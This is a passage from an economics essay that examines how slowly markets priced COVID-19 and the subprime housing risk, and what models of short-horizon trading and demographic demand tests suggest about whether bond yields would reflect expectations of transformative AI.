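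The repricing date is also debatable. Jackwerth sees the full reaction only on 16 March, 56 days after the warning. Counting to the low a week later makes markets look even slower, but this is probably unfair because prices at the low may have been wrong. Davis, Liu and Sheng (2021), in *Stock Prices and Economic Activity in the Time of Coronavirus*, calculate that the crash was many times larger than a standard asset-pricing model implies. The US market had regained 73% of its losses by the end of May. Some of that recovery followed rescue measures by the Federal Reserve and Congress, so the March prices may have been reasonable for a world without a rescue.

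Share prices fell before economic activity did. Davis and colleagues tracked economic activity using Google's data on workplace visits. Global share prices fell 30% between 17 February and 12 March, before those visits began to decline.

### Bonds and oil moved in January

The 10-year Treasury yield started 2020 at roughly 1.90%, according to Fortune (2020). It had fallen to 1.51% by 31 January (PBS, *Stocks drop amid uncertainty over novel coronavirus impact*, 2020) and fell only another four basis points by 21 February. About nine-tenths of its fall before the stock market crash had therefore happened by the end of January. The 30-year yield was already at a record low on the Friday before the crash.

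Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, also fell, from $70 a barrel at the close on 6 January to below $54 on 4 February, its lowest price since December 2018. Measuring from the January peak overstates oil's reaction to the virus, because Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA revises forecast on coronavirus and warmer weather* (2020) attributes prices early that month to geopolitical events. It also attributes part of the weakness in demand to warm weather. From the January average of $64 reported by Petroleum News, the drop is about 16%.

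China's stock exchanges closed for the Lunar New Year after trading on 23 January. When they reopened on 3 February, the Shanghai Composite index fell 7.7% in a day, according to Caixin's *China Markets Tumble on Coronavirus Fallout Fears* (2020). That figure understates the selling, because more than 2,600 shares fell by the 10% daily limit. Travel-related stocks elsewhere had already fallen. Between 17 and 31 January, United Airlines lost 16.9% and Melco, a Hong Kong gambling company, lost 17.6%, according to Jung's *Chinese stock markets plunge as markets reopen after extended Lunar New Year*.

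The S&P 500 fell only 3.1% over those two weeks (Warner 2020, *'Irrational, herd behavior'*) and then recovered all of it. Riskier corporate bonds reacted even less. In a speech on the *BIS Quarterly Review, March 2020*, Borio and Shin (2020) said that markets had a short shock in January, then took a fairly benign view of the virus until the last week of February. Before that week, the extra interest that US companies paid to borrow, compared with the government, had drifted down to comparatively low levels.

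Government bonds, which the interest-rate argument relies on, moved sooner than shares. *A rude awakening for investors* (Bank for International Settlements, 2020) found that real long-term yields fell along with nominal ones. But bond investors were reacting to the prospect of a weaker economy and lower central bank rates within the year, so this doesn't show that they are good at pricing distant events. In late January, traders already saw a 68% chance of a rate cut in 2020. The Bank for International Settlements attributes much of the fall in the 10-year yield to a lower term premium, which suggests that many buyers mainly wanted a safe place for their money.

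Lower yields may have supported share prices, because they raise the present value of future profits. Some analysts gave that explanation at the time. If so, bond and share investors could have held much the same view of the virus, even though yields fell while share prices rose to a record.

### Companies that traded with China fell first

Investors also distinguished between US companies well before the general fall. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, divided early 2020 into three periods: Incubation (2 to 17 January), Outbreak (20 January to 21 February) and Fever (24 February to 20 March). They studied the non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the US stock market by value. They measured each company's exposure to China by how often its annual report mentioned buying from or selling to the country. They compared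 returns within each industry, adjusting for a company's size, profitability, valuation and usual sensitivity to the market.

In the Outbreak period, a company with about 13 more mentions of China than another (one standard deviation) returned 1.36 percentage points less. Over Incubation and Outbreak together, companies with any exposure to China returned 2.27 points less than comparable ones. This gap disappeared in the Fever period, and reversed in some estimates, as cases fell in China and rose in Europe and the US. During that period, companies with heavy debts or little cash did worse.

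The exposure measure is a little old, since the data on annual reports end in 2017. The US and China also signed a trade deal on 15 January, which complicates the comparison, though the deal should have helped companies that export to China.

So investors had noticed the virus, and executives had too. United Airlines discussed it with analysts on 22 January, two days after the warning date. But the early losses were small compared with what followed. The average company in the sample lost 38.8% between 2 January and 20 March, nearly all of it in the Fever period. A penalty of two points makes sense if investors expected factory closures and lost sales in China, and gave little thought to an epidemic at home.

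Country indices show a similar pattern. *Covid-19 and SARS* (2020), also from the Bank for International Settlements, compares share prices in early 2020 with those during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. After removing movements in the world market, it finds that US shares followed roughly the same path for the first 25 trading days of both outbreaks. Investors seem to have followed the news but relied on the wrong precedent.

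### Could investors have known?

The economist Robert Shiller later pointed out that the S&P 500 rose 3% in the 20 days after the WHO declared an emergency. Davis and colleagues quote him asking why investors would value shares more highly than ever just after the announcement of a possible global tragedy.

Extrapolating early case counts was not a reliable way to predict the crash, though people who call the markets' slow reaction an error argue that the growth in cases was public and anyone could extrapolate it. Confirmed cases rose from 444 at the time of the Wuhan lockdown to more than 17,200 on 3 February, doubling about every two days. At that pace, everyone on Earth would have caught the virus by the middle of March. China actually had 80,860 confirmed cases on 15 March, because its containment measures had worked. To predict the crash, an investor had to foresee that Europe and America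 would not contain the virus, even though China had, and that their governments would then shut down much of the economy.

The economist Scott Sumner defends investors in an April 2020 post on Econlib, an economics website. On 5 February, he had written that investors seemed to disagree with the experts who expected a pandemic, and he had kept his shares. Sumner admits that this was wrong, but denies that it was clearly irrational. China was quickly getting its epidemic under control, SARS had done little damage beyond the region, and on 20 February the US had only 15 known cases. Investors could reasonably have expected richer countries with weeks of notice to cope at least as well, and Sumner argues that the opposite outcome looks obvious only in hindsight.

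Davis and colleagues largely agree. Five earlier WHO emergencies had passed without a crash, and even the 1918 flu had only a modest effect on US share prices. They can't rule out that investors reacted too slowly, but they think it was still reasonable in mid-February to expect modest economic damage.

One reader of Sumner's post replied that markets will sometimes fail to predict things, but that in this case the "rationalists" did better with the same public information. Some members of this loose online community, which is interested in reasoning and forecasting, sold shares or bet on a fall before the crash. Another reader answered that at least one of them had raised the same alarm about the last three outbreaks, none of which became a catastrophe. Sumner concludes that the episode should reduce confidence in the efficient market hypothesis only slightly, because it doesn't help anyone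 recognise the next time well-informed outsiders are right and prices are wrong.

### What a 10% chance should have done to prices

Much of this disagreement is about probabilities, so it helps to put in some numbers. Suppose an index stands at 100 when investors learn of a virus that has a 10% chance of cutting share prices by 30% and otherwise does nothing. The index should go to

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97

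which is a fall of 3%. If the bad outcome then happens, the index drops from 97 to 70, or by 28%. A small dip followed by an enormous crash is what efficient prices would look like when an unlikely disaster comes true. The size of the crash in March therefore doesn't show that prices in February were wrong.

Investors will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a crash, because a dollar matters more to them when they are poorer. Jackwerth adjusts for this with a standard formula. In this example, a dollar after a 30% fall is worth (1/0.7)³, or about 2.9, times as much as a dollar without one. The 10% chance of a fall then counts as a 24% chance, so the index should fall by about 7%.

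The actual fall of 3.1% in the second half of January fits a 10% chance of a 30% fall if investors don't mind risk, and about a 4% chance if they do. Sumner's defence works well up to that point, but February is more difficult. By 19 February, the S&P 500 was about 1.7% above its level on 17 January. If investors still saw that 10% chance, other news must have raised share prices by almost 5% in a month, even without any adjustment for risk. Lower bond yields could have contributed, but that is a large rise to explain.

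Option prices are better evidence, because they show what investors would pay for protection against a crash. The VIX is an index, calculated from option prices, of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. It closed at around 14 on 19 February, well below its historical average of 20, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*. The VIX is an annualised percentage, so 14 corresponds to a monthly move of 14/√12, or about 4%. A 10% chance of a 30% fall within the month would by itself produce a monthly figure of √(0.1 × 0.9) × 30%, or 9%, and a VIX of about 31. By the same calculation, a VIX of 14 is consistent with at most about a 2% chance of such a fall, even if share prices would otherwise not have moved.

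Jackwerth's study makes it unlikely that investors expected the trouble to come later than that, because it includes options that expired as late as December 2020. An option that pays out only if the index ends below some level costs more when investors think that outcome more probable, or fear it more. Jackwerth uses prices for many different levels to infer a range of expected outcomes, then splits it into a normal scenario and a crash scenario. The centres of the two scenarios were around 600 index points apart on both 2 January and 20 February. On 16 March the gap was 1,461 points, and the crash scenario, centred on an index level of 1,505, had a weight of 42%.

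In mid-February, then, investors had priced in hardly any chance of disaster, rather than a 10% chance offset by unrelated good news. Many leading infectious disease experts already thought a pandemic was likely, so odds of 2% or less look too low. But they are easier to defend than they first appear. Someone who put the chance of a pandemic at 50% would get 2% by assuming that one pandemic in 25 causes a 30% crash, and no outbreak in the previous 120 years had caused a crash close to that size.

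### Tests for underreaction

A few studies have tested whether prices moved too little. Cheng (2020), in *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, examined VIX futures, contracts that let traders bet on the VIX's future level. Because these contracts gain value in a crash, they usually trade above a neutral forecast of the VIX, much as insurance costs more than the average claim. In March 2020 they traded below it. On 2 March the VIX stood at 33, and a simple statistical model forecast that it would be just above 30 on 18 March, but the contract for that date traded at 26. Ten days later, the contract stood at 58 and the forecast at 65. Buying the futures whenever they looked cheap would have been very profitable.

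Cheng found the same pattern in earlier periods when risk was rising, including 2008, so it is less likely to be a fluke. But the results can't distinguish mispricing from a rational explanation, such as traders expecting government bailouts to calm the market.

The test also provides little evidence about the month critics care about. On 21 February the futures were still priced above the forecast, as they normally are. The forecast uses only past values of the VIX, so it can't show whether the VIX itself should have been higher in early February given the news from Wuhan. Cheng found a slow reaction after the confirmation date.

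Monash University's *When COVID-19 first hit, Australian investors under-reacted. Why?* describes a similar result for Australia, where share prices drifted down from about 24 February instead of dropping at once. But as Ramelli and Wagner warn, bad news kept arriving, so nobody can tell whether a fall on a given day was a late response to old information or a prompt response to new information.

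In *What Do We Learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* (2020), Ru and colleagues found that stock markets in countries that had suffered from SARS reacted faster and more strongly in late January. Other markets began to fall sharply only in late February, after the outbreaks in South Korea and Italy. Because the same news was available everywhere, Ru and colleagues conclude that investors without experience of SARS underreacted.

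Trade could also explain this pattern, since many of the places that SARS hit hardest are close to China and trade heavily with it, so their companies had more to lose from an outbreak in Wuhan. But Ru and colleagues' other paper, which studies Google searches, finds that people in countries with SARS experience paid attention earlier, even after adjusting for trade with China and when looking only at countries outside Asia. Searching for information is not the same as trading on it, but the result suggests that familiarity made a difference. If so, that is a reason to expect slower reactions to transformative AI, which no investor has lived through.

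This comparison is the best evidence that US investors were too slow before the outbreak reached Italy. Even if they should have taken the virus seriously from 20 January, COVID-19 shows a lag of at most about a month in the world's most liquid share market. If low odds were still reasonable in mid-February, as Davis and colleagues argue, the error lasted little more than a week.

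## Why did housing risk stay mispriced for years?

House prices in 20 large US cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011, according to *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). Losses on the mortgages on those houses set off the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. This precedent is more useful than COVID-19 to critics of the interest-rate argument because markets took much longer to react.

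### How mortgages became bonds

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records or little proof that they can repay. In the 2000s, banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold bonds that paid out of the borrowers' monthly payments. Each pool backed a stack of bonds, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order from the bottom up. Saleuddin and Jansson (2021), in *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis*, describe a $2.6 billion Morgan Stanley deal from 2006. The top bonds, rated AAA, the highest credit rating, made up 81% of the deal and were safe until losses on the pool passed 18.7%. Near the bottom was a bond rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Ignoring smaller cushions such as surplus interest, it would start to lose money once pool losses passed 2.8% and be worthless at 3.8%. Losses wiped it out in August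 2008, and by February 2010 they had wiped out every bond below the AAA ones.

Banks also pooled 90 to 100 of these low-rated bonds at a time into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had their own AAA tranches.

The ABX index gave this market a public price. Each version averages the prices of credit default swaps on 20 bonds with the same rating, issued in the same half-year. At a price of 95, the buyer of insurance pays 5% of the face value up front plus a regular premium, so the price falls as insurance becomes more expensive.

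### Years from the warnings, months from the turn

No warning about housing has a date as clear as 20 January 2020. Some economists were writing about a housing bubble in 2003, and by 2004 others were publishing papers defending house prices as reasonable. In 2005, Robert Shiller calculated that real house prices had risen by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004, and his calculation circulated widely (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*). Tom Zimmerman, a mortgage analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, also began raising alarms about mortgage quality that year, according to a former colleague's memoir, *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally* (Stories.Finance).

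The turn in house prices is easier to date. Price growth collapsed from the spring of 2006, and prices peaked around the middle of the year (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*). The main national index was falling by the end of the third quarter, but its figures come out with a delay, so investors saw the fall only towards the end of the year. December 2006 is therefore a reasonable confirmation date.

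The ABX index for BBB bonds backed by 2005 mortgages did not move in 2006 and started to fall in the first quarter of 2007. The AAA version first showed signs of trouble in August, and the S&P 500 didn't peak until 9 October. The table gives the lags in months, counting from June where the starting date is known only as mid-year.

| Starting point | BBB index falls (February 2007) | AAA index falls (August 2007) | S&P 500 peaks (October 2007) |
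|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2003: early warnings of a bubble | 44 | 50 | 52 |
| Mid-2005: warnings with numbers attached | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| Mid-2006: house prices peak | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| December 2006: data show the fall | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The lag was about two to four years measured from the warning dates, but the riskier mortgage bonds reacted within two months of the confirmation date. Measuring from 2003 is harsh on investors, because anyone who acted on those early warnings had to wait three years for house prices even to stop rising.

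But two months is too generous, because prices still had far to fall after the first drop. The index for BBB- bonds from the second half of 2006 fell to 62.25 on 27 February 2007, recovered somewhat, and didn't reach a new low, 62.12, until June, according to a Bloomberg report in *How Might Subprime Issues Unravel?* (2007). If each bond would lose either everything or nothing, and traders wanted no extra compensation for risk, a price of 62 implies a 38% chance of total loss on top of whatever the regular premium covered. Nearly all of the bonds eventually lost everything. Saleuddin and Jansson found that only one BBB- bond from the 80 deals in the ABX indices had any principal left in 2020.

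The stock market is a less direct test, because most companies in the S&P 500 had little to do with mortgages. Still, the index reached a record high eight months after the price of insuring BBB mortgage bonds jumped, and two months after trouble spread to AAA bonds.

### Analysts knew the losses but doubted the fall

Gerardi and colleagues split the investors' problem into two parts. If f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time, then

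df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

Investors could have been wrong about how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices or about how fast those prices change.

To check whether anyone could have estimated the first factor in time, they fitted a default model to Massachusetts data from 2000 to 2004 and then fed in the actual house prices from later years. The model predicted about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 on homes that subprime borrowers bought in 2004, and 63% on homes they bought in 2005. Prices almost never fell in the original data, so the model had to extrapolate, but it would still have given a clear warning to anyone who expected prices to fall.

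They then read what analysts at five large banks had written between 2004 and 2006. The most revealing document is a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005, which estimated losses on a pool of new subprime mortgages under five scenarios:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
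| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

By 2012 the forecast loss on similar deals was about 22%. House prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario over the three years it covered, and then fell further, so Lehman's loss estimate for that scenario was good. But Lehman assigned poor probabilities to its scenarios. Averaged across the scenarios with those probabilities, house prices would grow by about 5% a year at first and the pool would lose 6.0%. If Lehman had given the meltdown a 50% chance and scaled down the other probabilities to match, the expected loss would have been 11.3%. That is about the same as in the pessimistic scenario, where losses were high enough to wipe out the lowest-rated bonds.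 Lehman's analysts could have reached a very different view of these investments without changing their model of losses.

JPMorgan's analysts compared cities to estimate how losses depend on house prices. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the borrowers took out their loans, 20% were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%, 2% were behind. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimates to a 20% fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35%, close to the actual rate of 39%.

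The rating agency Standard & Poor's did get the first factor wrong. In September 2005 it modelled house prices falling 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, and predicted losses of only 5.8%. Analysts at one bank ran the same scenario, predicted losses more than twice as large, and said publicly that the agency was understating the risk. They were still optimistic about subprime bonds because they didn't expect the scenario to happen.

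This optimism continued after house prices began to fall. In its housing market updates, JPMorgan reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and "continued stabilization" the following March. It described prices as "near the bottom" in September 2007, but the title of its November update began with "UGLY!"

### Was 5% a reasonable guess?

Judged by the historical record alone, the analysts' 5% chance of a meltdown wasn't absurd. In December 2005, one bank called the risk of a national fall "remote" because house prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. A crude way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened is to add one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of years, then divide. With no falls in 33 years, that gives 1/35, or about a 3% chance of a fall each year.

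But the record was a bad guide to 2005. It wasn't adjusted for inflation, and analysts at another bank pointed out at the time that real house prices had fallen many times. It also lumped together periods of very different growth. Real prices had grown by 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000, then by more than 7% a year for five years. This comparison helped persuade the hedge fund manager John Paulson to bet against mortgages. Even Lehman's base case assumed growth well above the long-run average, and Lehman put the chance of growth of at least 8% at 30%.

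The good performance of recent mortgages was weak evidence too. Analysts understood and wrote that while prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house or refinance, so hardly anyone had to default. The loans therefore looked safest when prices had risen the most, which is also when a fall would do the most damage.

Academic economists did no better as a group. Foote and colleagues argue that economic theory gave no clear prediction of where house prices were going at the peak of the boom. Because there was no expert consensus that a crash was likely, investors who thought it unlikely had a better excuse than share investors in February 2020, when many infectious disease specialists expected a pandemic.

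### Did people in the industry know better?

A popular explanation for the crisis is that insiders understood the danger and sold the bonds anyway. Calomiris (2008) blames a conflict of interest between asset managers and the clients whose money they invested. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) argues that the banks and brokers between borrowers and investors exploited gaps in both sides' knowledge for short-term gain.

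Analysts' reports can't settle this, because banks that sell mortgage bonds have reasons to publish optimistic forecasts about them. Cheng and colleagues instead studied insiders' purchases of their own homes, a decision in which insiders had every reason to act on their beliefs. They took the public list of attendees at the 2006 American Securitization Forum, the industry's largest conference, and picked out mid-level managers who bought or sold securitised mortgages. They then looked up these managers' home purchases and sales in public records.

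The first comparison group was share analysts who didn't cover homebuilders. They worked for similar firms, so they probably received similar bonuses during the boom and had similar amounts to spend on houses. The second was a random sample of lawyers who didn't specialise in real estate.

If the mortgage managers had seen the crash coming, the most alert of them should have sold homes before 2007. Since moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers had at least avoided buying second homes or trading up to more expensive ones between 2004 and 2006. They found no evidence of either selling or this weaker form of caution. The managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, especially in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more than in New York. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those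 of the comparison groups.

The study doesn't measure what the managers thought about subprime neighbourhoods, where they didn't live. Some could also have hedged in ways that don't appear in property records, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares. But it is hard to see why people who privately expected a housing crash would buy a second home in Los Angeles.

The distribution of losses supports the same conclusion. By June 2008, Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Six of the ten firms with the biggest losses owned companies that made subprime loans. Some executives at Bear Stearns, the bank most closely associated with the subprime market, had invested heavily in two of its hedge funds that reported enormous losses in June 2007. Foote and colleagues add that buyers who suspect a seller of hiding something usually offer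 less or walk away. Investors in the 2000s did neither, even when the paperwork stated that nobody had checked the borrowers' incomes.

This doesn't rule out bad incentives in the industry. Many studies have found that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans on, and Cheng and colleagues think weak incentives and optimistic beliefs reinforced each other. A lender who is sure that house prices will rise has little reason to check a borrower's income. People can also come to believe what earns them money, and a test of whether their beliefs are sincere would miss that influence.

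Incentives may be the main reason knowledge didn't spread inside the banks. In 2005, Zimmerman's team at UBS was publishing estimates that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB mortgage bonds, while UBS was creating and buying CDOs made of such bonds. The CDO analysts didn't model house prices. They assumed that BBB bonds would rarely run into trouble together because they rarely had in the past. A national fall in house prices then hit all the bonds at once. Investors lost money on about nine-tenths of the AAA-rated CDO bonds from 2006, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary AAA mortgage bonds. Foote and colleagues can't say why nobody at UBS connected the two analyses, but suggest that the people who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or nobody to listen.

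### A market for the bet existed a year before prices moved

The third possible explanation is that pessimists had no way to influence prices, so prices reflected only what optimists thought. Houses are hard to bet against, and for much of the boom there was no standard contract for betting against subprime bonds either.

This could explain part of the lag before 2006, but not the final year. The ABX index began trading on 19 January 2006, and most major hedge funds, fund managers and dealers were using it within the month, according to GlobalCapital's *ABX Launch Prompts Dispersion, Arbitrage Trading*. It was also usually easier to trade than the bonds. Yet the price of insuring BBB bonds stayed flat for the rest of the year while house prices peaked and began to fall. Enough investors were willing to sell insurance cheaply to meet the pessimists' demand.

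Even before 2006, investors could have pushed subprime bond prices down by declining to buy the bonds, which required no special contract, but demand grew.

The evidence therefore suggests that the lag arose mainly because investors underestimated the chance of a fall in house prices. Most analysts knew what such a fall would do, managers in the business put their own money into housing, and prices stayed stable for a year after a market for betting against housing had opened. Bad incentives made the losses larger and probably helped the underestimate persist. The lack of a way to bet against housing matters mainly for the early years, when warnings were also least precise.

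### Prices may then have fallen too far

The AAA index kept falling until early 2009. On 30 June 2009, insuring AAA bonds from the first half of 2006 still cost about 67% of their face value up front. Stanton and Wallace concluded in *The Bear's Lair* (2011) that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could justify AAA prices during the crisis.

Stanton and Wallace's simplest calculation assumes that a quarter of the loans are repaid early. If all the remaining borrowers default and lenders recover 34% of each loan, the pool loses 0.75 × 0.66, or about half its value, which is just enough to justify the price. With any higher recovery, no default rate could justify it, and they considered 34% far below any recovery rate on record in the US mortgage market. They also found that the index moved with short selling of shares in investment banks that held a lot of mortgages. This suggests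 that the firms that would normally sell insurance were short of capital, so the price of insurance rose well above the expected losses.

Saleuddin (2016), in *Should credit risks be marked to market in crisis?*, objects that these assumptions were out of date. By June 2009 lenders were recovering only about 30% on average, and borrowers were repaying early at about 4% a year rather than the assumed 25%. The calculation also covers only one period, although the insurance lasts as long as the bonds do. In Saleuddin's three-year version, with 10% of loans repaid early each year, defaults of 30% a year and a recovery rate of 20% would wipe out the AAA bonds.

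That makes the price possible but not obviously right. Defaults were running at about 20% a year in mid-2008. At that rate, the same model shows little or no loss on the AAA bonds if lenders recover 30%. To justify the price, traders had to expect either a much worse housing market or heavy losses for well over three years.

Part of the gap may be compensation for risk. *Discussion of "The Bear's Lair"* (Collin-Dufresne, 2009) warns against comparing the default rates implied by prices with historical averages. A national housing collapse hurts nearly all investors at once, so they will pay more than the expected loss for insurance against it. If read as a forecast, the price of that insurance can therefore imply impossibly large losses even if nobody expects them.

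The bonds' eventual performance doesn't settle the question either. Few AAA mortgage bonds from 2006 suffered losses, but that count includes deals with safer mortgages. The ABX index also tracked the AAA bonds that were last in line for repayment, which may not officially default for decades, even when the mortgage pool clearly can't repay them. Saleuddin and Jansson find that late payments and the shrinking cushion below the AAA bonds explain a substantial part of the index's movements from 2007 to 2013. They accept that the early 2009 prices look too low in hindsight, but nobody could be sure then how far the government would go to rescue the housing market. The same uncertainty applies to the share prices of March 2020.

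An overshoot is therefore likely, though its size is unclear. A market that reacts late doesn't necessarily move to the right price. If bond yields ever jumped on news about AI, the new level could overstate investors' expectations of transformative AI, especially if many of them had to sell at once.

### What could carry over to AI

Of the three explanations, the lack of a market helps critics of the interest-rate argument least, because investors have been able to sell Treasury bonds or bet on higher yields for decades. Such a bet may still not be worth making.

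Incentives could matter, since a fund manager whose clients check results every year gains little from being right about 2035. But the housing evidence offers only limited support for this explanation, because people also misjudged housing risk with their own money.

The explanation that investors misjudged the probability applies more easily to transformative AI. Analysts in 2005 had decades of data without a national fall in house prices, and they treated one as nearly impossible. Investors today have even less relevant data, because no large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year. The same mistake would be hard to spot in interest rates. If investors gave transformative AI a 5% chance within twenty years, the same probability Lehman gave its housing meltdown scenario over three years, the 30-year real rate would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher in the 2023 model of Chow and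 colleagues.

The lag could also be longer for AI than it was for housing, because bond investors have no agreed estimate of how AI would affect bond prices. Housing analysts had already worked out what falling house prices would do to a BBB bond, so once they accepted that prices would fall, they knew roughly what the bond was worth. Economists disagree about whether faster growth from AI would raise or lower real rates, so investors could become convinced that the growth was coming and still not know which way to trade.

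Banks may also have a split like the one inside UBS when it comes to AI. Many of the people who set Treasury prices specialise in inflation, budgets and central banks, while those who follow AI closely are more likely to trade technology shares. A bank could employ both groups without anyone working out what a short AI timeline would mean for a 30-year bond.

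## Do markets lag longer when an event is further away?

Prices reacted to COVID-19 and housing risk at roughly the pace at which each unfolded. US shares took five weeks to fall after the first warning about a virus whose early case count doubled every two days. Mortgage bonds took two to four years to fall after warnings about a housing boom that itself lasted years. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that people keep their existing beliefs until decisive evidence appears, which takes longer when an event unfolds slowly.

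AI is hard to place on this scale because people disagree about both when the transition will start and how fast it will go. An event's pace determines how quickly evidence builds up, while its distance determines how long an investor who already believes in it must wait to be proved right. The economy could look ordinary for fifteen years and then change within months, so investors would wait a long time and then have little time to react.

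### Why an informed trader might not trade

In the traditional view, markets don't lag longer when an event is further away. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) sets out the reasoning before arguing against it. A trader who plans to sell in five minutes cares about the price in five minutes. That price depends on what buyers will then expect the price to be five minutes later, and so on until the asset pays out. So even the most impatient trader has to care about the final payout.

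This works only if somebody well informed is there to buy at every step. Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, modelled a market in which that isn't certain. In each period there may be a trader with private information about a distant event, but that trader can hold the asset only for a limited time, and trading is costly. If the information is good news, the decision goes like this:

1. The trader knows that the asset is too cheap.
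2. If the event will happen before the trader has to sell, buying is profitable, because the event will raise the price.
3. If the event comes later, the trader makes money only if another informed trader has pushed up the price in the meantime.
4. That second trader faces the same problem, and buys only if a third is likely to follow. The chain has to continue until the event.
5. If the chain is likely to break, the first trader doesn't buy, and the information stays out of the price.

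Dow and Gorton conclude that informed traders wait until the event is close enough.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how close that might be. Suppose an asset will gain 20 points when the event happens, holding it costs one point a year, and every trader has to sell after a year. There is an 80% chance that another informed trader will then be ready to buy. Otherwise the price is unchanged and the trader loses a point. One year before the event, an informed trader would pay up to 20 − 1 = 19 points above the uninformed price. Two years before, the limit is 0.8 × 19 − 1 = 14.2 points. It keeps shrinking in the same way and is below zero nine years before the event, so nobody buys then.

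| Chance that an informed buyer follows | Most a trader would pay five years before the event | Earliest that anyone buys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing | 4 years before |
| 80% | 4.8 points | 8 years before |
| 90% | 9.0 points | 11 years before |
| 100% | 15.0 points | 19 years before |

The last row shows the traditional view, in which holding costs are the only limit on the market's foresight. A 10% chance of a break at each step cuts that foresight from 19 years to 11.

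Dow and Gorton's traders have private information, but much of the evidence about AI is public. If all investors drew the same conclusion from it, they would refuse to trade at the old price, and the price would change without a chain of traders. The model is relevant only if few investors see what the evidence means for bonds, which is roughly what the critics believe. Transformative AI also has no scheduled arrival date, so a trader can't work out how many others would have to follow.

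Froot and his coauthors reach a similar result by limiting what each trader can learn. In their model, an asset's value is a + b, and each trader can study either a or b. Traders who can wait for the payout split between the two, because there is little profit in information that many others are already trading on. Traders who have to sell early do better if they study what others study. They profit when others buy on the same information just after them, and someone who alone had studied b would have to sell before b affected the price. Everyone can therefore end up studying a, even though they are all rational. Froot and his coauthors quote a bank's head of currency trading from 1988: "I can't afford to be five steps ahead of everybody else in the market." In the bond market, a might be the next inflation report and b the arrival of transformative AI.

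The result fails if new informed traders arrive who can hold the asset until it pays out, because the price then reflects both a and b again. Pension funds and insurers hold bonds for decades, but often to match what they owe, which doesn't require a view on AI.

Traders have several reasons not to wait for a price to correct. Dow, Han and Sangiorgi (2024), in *The short-termism trap*, mention the need to show results, the cost of carrying a position, and lenders who demand more collateral when the position loses money. Clients may also withdraw money after a bad year, an idea that Guembel (2005), in *Trading on Short-Term Information*, attributes to earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny. The longer a price takes to correct, the longer a trader's money is unavailable for other trades, which discourages the trades that would correct the price sooner.

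But prices can still be informative when investors have short horizons. *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading* (Cespa and Vives, 2015) models a market of short-term, privately informed investors. The market can settle into either of two stable states, one with more informative prices than the other. So theory can explain why prices might not reflect a distant event, but it can't show that this happens in practice.

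### A test using births

Toy makers and school bus companies offer an unusually clean test of how far ahead investors look, because births predict demand for toys and school buses years in advance. *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007) examines when share prices respond to such predictable changes in demand. If investors look far enough ahead, shares in school bus companies should rise when a large generation is born. If they look only five years ahead, the shares should rise later, when the extra demand is five years away.

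DellaVigna and Pollet studied 48 US industries between 1939 and 2003. For each year, they forecast the size of every age group from the population at the time, death rates and birth rates. They used household surveys to estimate how much people of different ages spent on each product. They combined the two to forecast demand for everything from children's books to nursing homes, using only information available at the time. Their main results cover the 20 industries most sensitive to changes in the age of the population in each year from 1974 to 2003.

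The forecasts predicted profits, so investors had good reason to care about them. One extra percentage point of yearly demand growth raised the average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) from 11.1% to 13.8%.

Share prices responded late to demand growth that was five to ten years away. One extra percentage point of yearly growth over that period predicted that an industry's shares would return 8.9 percentage points more over the next year, after adjusting for movements in the whole market. If investors had already priced in that growth, it would not have predicted any extra return. Demand growth over the next five years did not predict returns to a statistically significant degree, which suggests that prices already reflected it. A full point is an unusually large difference in demand growth, but a typical difference of about 0.6 points still predicts an extra return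 of around five points.

DellaVigna and Pollet tested each year ahead separately and found that demand growth four to eight years away predicted returns, with the largest effect at seven years. Investors seem to notice a change once it is within about five years, which is also the furthest ahead that share analysts forecast earnings. A portfolio based on this pattern earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk.

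These estimates are imprecise, because the age of a population changes slowly and thirty years contain few separate episodes of change. Controlling for whatever affected all industries in a given year lowers the 8.9 estimate to 6.9 and makes it only marginally significant. Over the whole period from 1939, the estimates are between 5 and 6.2. DellaVigna and Pollet also can't rule out that the extra returns compensated investors for some unmeasured risk.

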